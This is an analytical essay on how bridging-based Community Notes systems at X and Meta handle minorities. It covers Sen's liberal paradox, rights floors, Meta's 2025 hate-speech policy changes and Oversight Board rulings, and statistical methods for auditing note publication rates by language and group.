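In Amartya Sen's example, one of two men may read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, or neither may. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The second, who likes such books, would most like to make the prude read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

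The prude and the second man should presumably each decide for himself whether to read a book. The second man prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so under his right "the second man reads" ranks above "nobody reads". The prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so under his right "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads". But both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the second man reads". These three rankings form a circle, so each outcome ranks below another under one of the conditions.

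A bridging system treats unanimous approval as the best possible result. If Sen is right, unanimous approval isn't always enough, even when everyone affected has voted. Two critics wanted to limit the principle of individual freedom to choices that don't affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that people are often unhappy about what others read, wear or say, so a principle that stops applying whenever somebody objects does nothing for minorities. A rights floor that both camps can agree to set aside has the same problem.

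Nozick responded by taking rights out of the ranking. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, he wrote that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". Rights are applied first and the group then chooses among the remaining options, as with a rights floor. The drawback is that the second man reads the book, although both men would have preferred the prude to read it.

Other philosophers reply that people can waive their rights. The prude could agree to read the book on condition that the other man doesn't. This suggests that a floor should let the people it protects make exceptions for themselves, as when a lesbian uses a word for herself that would be an insult from a stranger. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can persist even when the description of rights allows for people seeing the same event differently.

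### Meta's two tests for a note

According to the Oversight Board's opinion on notes outside the United States, Meta publishes a note only if it gets enough agreement from raters and does not break the company's Community Standards. Automated systems, specialised teams and expert reviewers check notes against the standards. This check sets a minimum level of protection for people's rights, but only where the standards protect them.

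On 7 January 2025, the day it announced Community Notes, Meta also relaxed those standards and renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* and found that Meta had deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of offline violence. The new text allows users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. EFF, a digital rights organisation, points out that Meta still prohibits the same allegation about people with other protected characteristics.

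Meta lets users argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and lets them argue the same about gay people on religious grounds, according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025). Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reports that new guidance for moderators listed calling a transgender person "it" as now allowed. Meta kept its bans on many slurs, on blackface and on Holocaust denial, as Fortune (2025) notes.

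Suppose someone writes a note under a transgender teacher's post, claiming that being transgender is a mental illness and linking to an article. The new standards allow that claim, so whether the note is shown depends on the raters. In the United States, one of the two camps would probably reject it, but in a country where both camps share the prejudice, probably nothing would stop it. The standards would still block a note that called Muslims mentally ill because of their religion, however many raters liked it.

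GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that a Meta document examined by an Australian royal commission gives "immigrants are criminals" as an example of an allowed statement. Most Turkish respondents in 2017 held similar views of Syrians, so bridging would offer little protection against such a statement in a Turkish consultation, and Meta's standards would add no protection.

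### The Oversight Board's response and the position now

The Oversight Board first addressed the changes in April 2025, when it decided 11 cases. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had assessed their effects on human rights. The Board asked for an assessment covering LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, with updates every six months. It also told Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy because the term is not neutral.

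In two of those cases, a majority of the Board let Meta keep videos that mocked a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom and objected to a transgender athlete's victory. The majority found the videos offensive but thought they concerned a matter of public debate and were unlikely to cause imminent violence or discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* called the decision disastrous and said the majority had ignored research on Libs of TikTok, an account known for such posts.

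Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its advice on policy. In March 2026 the company was still "assessing feasibility" of dropping the word "transgenderism", according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning*. In July, Benjamin Good, its director of content policy, told the Australian commission that Meta had made the changes to let people debate immigration, gender and sexuality. He described enforcement as "reactive", meaning that Meta scans fewer posts and relies more on users to report them. GCN reports that removals of hateful content have fallen by 79%. That figure covers posts in general, not notes, and does not separate the effect of looser rules from that of less scanning.

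Some of the old protection remains. In September 2026, the Oversight Board found that a deepfake video of a British local politician contained hate speech against refugees, and it overruled Meta's decision to leave the video up (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*).

### Limits at X and Anthropic

X has a similar rule. According to its guide to Community Notes, the company moderates notes only if they break its general rules, which forbid attacks on people because of their caste, among other characteristics. Under those rules, the caste slur in the note about Laxman Yadav should have disqualified it, but X had not removed the note when somebody took the screenshot that Chaudhary published. X also has a separate factor model for abusive notes, but it depends on raters agreeing that a note is abusive, so it is not a rights floor.

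Anthropic's limits for its Claude models are stricter but cover less. *Claude's Constitution* contains a few "hard constraints", such as never helping build weapons capable of mass casualties and never producing child sexual abuse material. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against anything else, and it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. None of them concerns insults or discrimination against minorities. The document does tell Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, even if the business instructs it to, but this is not a hard constraint.

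### When the authors share the majority's bias

The people who write the list of rights may have the same prejudices as the raters. Meta's experience supports this worry. GCN reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the company's January 2025 changes partly to "recent elections" and a "cultural tipping point". If a company revises its protections when public opinion shifts, they will be weakest when a minority most needs them.

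A company could tie its standards to an outside text that it can't amend, such as a human rights treaty, and let an independent body interpret them. The Oversight Board does some of this, though Meta can decline its policy advice. Outside law isn't guaranteed to protect minorities either. Bosnia's constitution bars Roma and Jews from the presidency, and a court ruling in their favour has not changed that.

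A simpler safeguard is to replace the name of the group in each rule with the name of another group and see whether the verdict changes. Meta's rule on mental illness fails this test because it allows allegations of mental illness about gay people but not about Muslims. The test can't catch every bias. For example, a ban on face coverings treats all religions alike on paper but affects only those that require them. The test also doesn't help a group whose disadvantage nobody has thought to list. But even an incomplete set of rules excludes some things that bridging would approve, and Meta's bans on slurs and Holocaust denial apply however the raters vote.

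### Wrongful removal of minorities' own posts

A rule meant to protect a minority can also lead to the removal of that minority's own posts. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey in which all three groups reported more removals than other people did, but for different reasons. Conservatives often lost posts that broke the rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender people often lost posts about transgender or queer issues, or posts that platforms wrongly classed as adult content, while Black people often lost posts about racism. These are users' own accounts, so they are weak evidence of how often platforms make mistakes.

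The Board's cases show how such mistakes happen. In one of the April 2025 cases, Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a word the artist was using self-referentially, which the rules allow. In 2026 it removed a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbian couples, which contained the reclaimed slur "sapatão". Meta's reviewers had focused on one image and overlooked the rest of the post, and Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* quotes the Board's complaint about "repeated errors" with slurs that people use about themselves.

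A fairly accurate filter can still exclude many harmless notes. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 notes about group C, 50 of which demean the group, and a classifier flags 90% of those 50 and 5% of the rest. The filter would exclude 45 harmful notes and about 48 harmless ones. The harmless ones could easily include a correction that quotes an insult to explain it, and if the filter runs before rating, no rater will see that correction.

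There is a case for checking notes after they are rated instead. According to the Oversight Board, Meta reported in September 2025 that only about 6% of notes were published. If 60 of the 1,000 notes win enough agreement, trained reviewers could read all 60 alongside the surrounding conversation, which they could hardly do for all 1,000. Because the platform decides on each note separately, checking late doesn't deprive anyone of a better alternative. However, raters from C would have to read the insults, so a platform might exclude the most obvious slurs before rating and check doubtful notes afterward.

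### Rights that conflict

People who agree on a list of rights can still disagree about which posts it rules out. Two Oversight Board cases concerned posts from before the European elections of June 2024. A Polish party had used a racist slur in a post about migration, and a German post generalised about immigrants as gang rapists. A majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove both, partly because such posts can do harm as they accumulate. A minority, applying the same human rights standards, argued that the German post did not accuse all or most immigrants, and that removal requires a likely and imminent threat of violence or discrimination.

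One reply is to word rights narrowly enough that at least one option always satisfies all of them, as Anthropic does with its hard constraints. A platform can nearly always satisfy them by not publishing a note, because nobody has a right to attach a statement to someone else's post. A contributor whose note isn't published can still say the same thing in their own post. Removing a post restricts its author's speech much more.

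This is a reason to hold notes to a stricter standard than posts. The argument that kept the two videos about transgender people online concerns what users may say in their own name. It is much weaker for a banner that Meta places beneath a transgender teacher's post. Meta applies the same Community Standards to notes and posts, with some differences in enforcement. A separate rule that notes may not demean a protected group would restore the protection the teacher lost in 2025, while limiting public debate very little.

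### How much to leave to the raters

A long list of rights could leave raters with almost nothing to decide. Nozick added that the group chooses among the remaining options "if there are any choices left to make!" Suppose a consultation has 100 statements and each right rules out a tenth of them, independently of the others. Three rights would leave about 73 statements and 20 would leave about 12. The excluded statements may include those with the most support.

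Broad rules can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect. A rule against anything that puts a religious minority in a bad light would exclude a true note about abuse in one of the group's schools, even if the victims belonged to the minority and wrote the note themselves.

A short list of rules could prohibit threats, slurs and claims that a group is inferior, and leave questions of fact to the raters, but it would miss the hard cases. For example, it would allow a note that cites how many Syrian and Afghan defendants came before Turkish courts without mentioning acquittals, because the note contains no slur.

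A rights rule that only excludes notes cannot help a correction win approval. In the most dangerous cases, a platform can remove the false post without agreement among raters. Meta says it still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and that notes do not replace this policy. This policy could protect Syrians from a false rumour of looting if Meta acts quickly. During the British riots of 2024, Meta did not designate the UK a high-risk location until 6 August. By then, users had published all three posts advocating violence against immigrants and Muslims that the Oversight Board later ordered Meta to remove.

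## Checking published results for unequal harm

Outsiders can compare a bridging system's results for one group with its results for everyone else to check whether it fails that group. On X, they have mostly compared languages, because the company releases the text of every note but nothing about contributors' religion, caste or country.

### Notes in South Asian languages

In June 2025 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a research organisation, counted 1,737 Community Notes in South Asian languages out of 1.85 million, or 0.094%. The region has about 4.9% of X's monthly users, according to CSOH's *X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis*. The gap is large, but many South Asians post in English, so the number of misleading posts in each language would be a better basis for comparison than the number of users. Bassett (2025), in *How X’s Community Notes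 Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, proposes a measure of this kind, which she calls "coverage parity", based on whether posts in Tamil, for example, get their proportional share of fact-checking.

Bassett, CSOH's research director, counts slightly fewer notes, 1,608, and says that X had shown only 37 of them, or 2.3%. The worldwide figure was 8.25%, according to the Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*. The alliance, which wants Meta to keep professional fact-checkers in India, made its own count in December 2025 and found 2,241 notes in ten Indian languages, of which X rated 55 helpful and 17 not helpful.

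Another 1,928 notes (86%) had the status "needs more ratings". That doesn't prove a shortage of ratings, because a note keeps this status when its raters disagree across the axis, however many of them there are. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 87.7% of all notes on X had the same status. The share of notes that reached a verdict, favourable or not, is more informative. It was 3% for the Indian-language notes and about 12% for notes worldwide. Of the notes that reached a verdict, 76% of the Indian-language ones passed, compared with about two-thirds worldwide. This looks more like a shortage of ratings than like rejection.

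CSOH also reports that fewer than 40% of drafts in South Asian languages meet the "helpful + bridging" requirement, compared with about 65% in English. These rates are easy to misread. Andreou and Sirivianos found in their refit of X's ratings that X publishes 10.85% of notes overall, and a reader who compares the figures might conclude that notes in South Asian languages do better than average.

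The percentages have different denominators. Bassett explains that hers refer to a second stage, which a note reaches only after enough raters have called it helpful. The 10.85% is a share of all notes with at least five ratings. If the 37 notes that appeared are the ones that passed the second stage, "fewer than 40%" means that at least 93 notes reached it. Up to about 1,500 others may never have reached it. It is also unclear how CSOH separated the two stages. CSOH describes the first as a vote in which 40% of raters must find a note helpful, but in the formula that X published, 0.40 is the threshold for the note intercept, which measures helpfulness and bridging together.

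Publication rates depend on which notes are counted. The alliance's table implies that X published 3.2% of Hindi notes (40 of 1,264). Six months later, Andreou and Sirivianos reported 8.39%. They left out notes with fewer than five ratings, which have little chance of publication, and counted as Hindi any note containing Devanagari, a script that Marathi and Nepali also use.

### Adjusting for the number of ratings

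A note can't bridge two camps until people from both have rated it. In the data of June 2026, Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. About 51.0% of them had fewer than 20 ratings, compared with 33.2% of all notes. That would lower their publication rate even if X treated every language alike. Suppose X published 2% of notes with fewer than 20 ratings and 14% of the rest, whatever the language. The rates for Greek notes and for all notes would then be

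$0.510 \times 2\% + 0.490 \times 14\% \approx 7.9\%$

$0.332 \times 2\% + 0.668 \times 14\% \approx 10.0\%$

To remove this effect, Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into six bands, from 5–9 ratings up to 500 or more. They calculated the share of Greek notes that X published in each band, $p_k$, and averaged these shares using the proportion of *all* notes in each band, $G_k$:

$\text{adjusted rate} = \sum_k G_k\, p_k$

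In the invented example, this gives Greek notes a rate of 10.0%, the same as everyone else's. The table shows some of the real results, with 95% intervals for the two languages whose rates started below the overall one.

| Notes | Number | Median ratings | Published | Published, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% (9.96–13.50) |
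| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% (8.17–10.41) |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |

The adjustment closes the Greek gap completely. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that Greek notes mainly lack raters, and that X's rule does not treat them worse. Their conclusion is reasonable on average, but the average combines two opposite results. In every band below 100 ratings, Greek notes did worse than other notes with similar numbers of ratings. With 100 or more ratings, they did better. In the band from 100 to 499, X published 30.7% of Greek notes, against 17.7% of all notes. That band contains only 254 Greek notes, but about half of the Greek notes that X published came from it.

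For Hindi, the number of ratings explains a little over a third of the gap. The rest could come from unequal treatment or from what the notes are about. CSOH found that note-writing in South Asian languages jumps ten- to twenty-fold around elections, and X publishes few notes about elections (7.4% of those that Andreou and Sirivianos identified, mostly in English). If Hindi notes are more political than most, X would probably publish a smaller share of them. The makeup of the rater pool might matter too. Andreou and Sirivianos could not separate these explanations because they had only ten languages and one snapshot of the data.

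The adjusted rate is useful for evaluating X's rule. But a person targeted by a false story in Greek has more reason to care about the unadjusted rate, because the story goes uncorrected whether the correction failed because of the rule or for lack of raters.

### When publication brings in the ratings

The adjustment assumes that the number of ratings affects whether a note is published, and not the other way round. But many more people see a note once it is public, and some of them rate it. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge this and therefore report both rates.

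The problem can hide unequal treatment entirely. Suppose there are 100 notes in a majority language and 100 equally good ones in a minority language, each with 15 ratings. X publishes 20 of the first set and 10 of the second. The published notes then attract attention and gather more than 100 ratings each, while the others stay at 15. An auditor who checks later finds the following.

| Final number of ratings | Majority language: published | Minority language: published |
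|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 90 |
| More than 100 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

The two languages have identical rates within each band. Of all 200 notes, 85% are in the lower band and 15% are in the upper band, so the adjusted rate for each language is 0.85 × 0% + 0.15 × 100%, or 15%. The auditor would conclude that the minority language merely lacks ratings, although X published its notes half as often.

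X's data include the time of each rating and the history of each note's status, so an auditor could use only ratings that publication could not have influenced. The auditor could take all notes that were still unpublished six hours after they were written, group them by their ratings at that point, and compare how many in each group X later published. This method leaves out notes that X published within six hours, so the auditor would have to repeat it with shorter periods.

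The answer affects what X should do. CSOH suggests temporarily lowering the threshold for languages with few notes, and Bassett wants agreement among a small group of Bengali raters to count for as much as agreement among a larger English group. Andreou and Sirivianos propose recruiting more raters instead. They argue that their adjusted figures do not support a lower threshold, and that lowering it would be most dangerous in small communities, where an organised group can most easily take over the ratings. But if the adjustment hides some unequal treatment, recruiting raters would solve only part of the problem.

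### False posts during the Southport riots

Studies that begin with notes can't detect a falsehood that nobody tried to correct. To measure omission, a researcher has to begin with posts.

After the Southport stabbings of July 2024, posts on X falsely described the attacker as a Muslim or an asylum seeker. The Oversight Board cites research on the riots that followed, in which only one of 1,060 posts by five accounts that spread falsehoods had a Community Note. But an X representative told MPs that notes had given "useful context" during the riots, according to Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025).

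The figure of one in 1,060 is alarming, but it isn't an omission rate. The 1,060 posts are everything the five accounts shared, including opinions and any true statements, and nobody would expect a note on most of those. Other researchers have used narrower samples:

- Demos, a British think tank, studied posts about the attack and the riots for which someone had drafted a note, as Ball (2025), in *the Southport riots and Twitter’s failure*, reports.
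- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked at false or misleading posts about a driver who hit a crowd in Liverpool in May 2025. The results are in CCDH's *Fuelling Hate* (2025).
- NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, checked posts with false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Outlook India's *X’s Community Notes Failed To Flag 93% Of False US Midterm Claims* (2026).
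- CCDH (2024) had earlier examined misinformation about that year's US election for which contributors had written accurate notes.

| Event | Posts counted | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| Southport riots, 2024 | All posts by five accounts | 0.1% |
| Southport riots, 2024 | Posts with a draft note | Under 5% |
| Liverpool crash, 2025 | False or misleading posts | 3.6% (2 of 55) |
| US midterms, 2026 | Posts with false claims | 6.9% |
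| US election, 2024 | Misleading posts with an accurate draft | 26% |

None of these figures shows that X served Muslims or asylum seekers worse than other people. The closest comparison is between the Liverpool crash, where many of the false posts denied that the driver was white, and the midterms, which have no particular connection with a minority. But with only 55 posts, the true rate for Liverpool could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%, and the midterm figure is well within that range. The rate in the last row is much higher, but CCDH counted only posts with an *accurate* draft, whereas the Demos sample included posts with any draft.

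A fair comparison would match posts from the riots that lied about Muslims or asylum seekers with posts from the same days that lied about, for example, the police or the prime minister. The matched posts should have had similar numbers of views, and reliable sources should have contradicted both sets at about the same time. The comparison would need to leave out threats, because a note can't correct a threat. That would remove more than one in five of the Demos posts, which directly threatened racialised groups, according to Big Issue.

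The timing of sources matters because contributors need something to cite. After the Liverpool crash, the police quickly announced that the suspect was a white British man, partly to prevent a repeat of Southport. Contributors had an official source almost at once, but 53 of the 55 posts still had no visible note, so a lack of sources can't be the whole explanation in that case.

Even a clear gap would not show that Muslims fall outside X's axis, because Britain's main camps may simply disagree about immigration, with one approving a correction and the other blocking it. The ratings of unpublished drafts would help to distinguish the causes. Approval from only one camp would indicate ordinary polarisation, low approval from both would be consistent with shared hostility, and very few ratings would suggest neglect. An extra axis would not help in the first case, although Muslims lose a correction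 in all three.

### How to audit results for one group

Nobody seems to have published an audit that starts with posts about a minority, asks members of that minority which posts do harm, and compares the results with similar posts about other people. There is therefore no estimate of how often published notes demean a group outside the main divide, or how much more often falsehoods about such a group go uncorrected than falsehoods about other people.

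The auditor should collect posts whether or not they have notes. One way, described in Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, is to start from posts that the news agency AFP has fact-checked and then look for notes on them. That sample leaves out whatever fact-checkers overlooked, so the auditor should add posts from keyword searches and from organisations that represent the group. The auditor should also collect posts promptly, because people often delete a post after a note appears on it, so a late sample makes notes look rarer than they were. Demos's view counts, for example, cover only posts that were still online nearly a year later.

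Independent experts should decide whether each post is false, and members of the group should decide whether it demeans or endangers them. Neither should know whether X published a note. Members of a group often disagree about what harms them, as the research on toxicity labels found, so the auditor should publish the spread of their answers as well as the average.

The auditor should match each post with one about someone else, in the same language and from the same week, with a similar audience and a claim that is about as easy to disprove. The auditor should not match posts by the ratings their notes received, for the reason given above. Matching them by how partisan the subject is helps the auditor get closer to the part of a group's disadvantage that ordinary polarisation doesn't explain, but the auditor should skip that step when measuring the total disadvantage.

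A correction can fail at several stages, and the auditor should count failures at each one. Suppose there are 400 false posts about a minority and 400 matched false posts about other subjects. Contributors draft accurate notes for 30% of the first set and 60% of the second, and X publishes a tenth of the drafts in both. The posts about the minority get 12 corrections and the matched posts get 24. A study that looked only at drafted notes would miss this difference because the publication rate is 10% in both sets.

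The share of views with a note attached is a better measure than the share of posts with one, because a note can appear after most people have seen the post. Ball reports that notes took an average of 19 hours to appear on the first day of the riots, and most posts get the bulk of their views within 24 hours. If a post gets 80% of its views before the note appears, the note can reach at most 20% of them.

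An auditor needs to know how many abusive notes reached readers, so the same judges should read the published notes about the group and about its counterparts. So far researchers have mostly found abuse in drafts. CSOH describes two South Asian drafts, one that called voters "Italian-mafia supporters" and one that insulted public institutions. X published neither, because one failed on helpfulness and the other on bridging.

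**Uncertainty.** Small groups produce small samples. If an auditor read the 37 South Asian notes that X had shown and found none demeaning, almost 8% of the notes the system produces could still be demeaning. The auditor needs about 430 posts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% coverage. There may not be that many false posts about a minority in a year, and copies of one rumour don't count as independent evidence. The 55 Liverpool posts all concerned a single crash, so even the wide range given above is too narrow. The auditor could combine several months or several rumours, and should publish the range even when it is too wide to support a conclusion.

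### Getting the data

An audit of this kind has the considerable advantage that it doesn't require working out raters' caste or religion, because it compares posts according to which group they are about. Raters' identities matter only for explaining a gap, for instance by showing that few Dalits rate notes in Hindi, and a voluntary survey might be enough for that.

DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) point out that X also does not record where its contributors are, so researchers use language as a stand-in, which works only for languages spoken mainly in one country. Japanese is one, and they report that X rates notes in Japanese helpful almost 40% more often than the global average. Greek is less clear-cut because Cypriots also write it, and researchers cannot tell where a note comes from if it is in English, which most Indian contributors probably use. An auditor also has to save each of X's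 releases before the next one replaces it.

Meta has released much less information. In September 2025 it said that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which it had published 6%, according to Dataconomy's *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (2025). Those figures imply about 900 published notes but don't show what the notes were about. DiResta and Mantzarlis urged the Oversight Board to give no advice on the expansion until Meta released more.

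Meta told the Board that it planned to publish downloadable data comparable to X's, including the text of notes, the places associated with them, every rating, and users' requests for notes. This data could be better than X's for checking unequal harm, because researchers would have the places instead of having to guess them from language, and the requests would identify posts that people wanted corrected but that never got a note. But in its June 2026 reply, Meta promised only to look for opportunities to share "more details" and set no date for releasing ratings.

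Researchers can already apply for access to the Meta Content Library, a collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta says an outside data centre, CASD, now reviews the applications. An auditor could draw the sample of posts from the library, but without ratings could tell only that a correction was missing, not whether raters had rejected it, disagreed about it or never seen it.

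European law may force more disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "design, functioning and use" of their services. DiResta and Mantzarlis mention harm to public debate and elections. Article 34 also covers fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study such risks. A researcher could use Article 40 to study how X's notes serve Roma people in Slovakia or Muslims in France. But the act leaves the first assessment to the platform, and it protects only people in the EU. Speakers of Tamil in India and of Indigenous languages in Guatemala still depend on what the companies choose to release.
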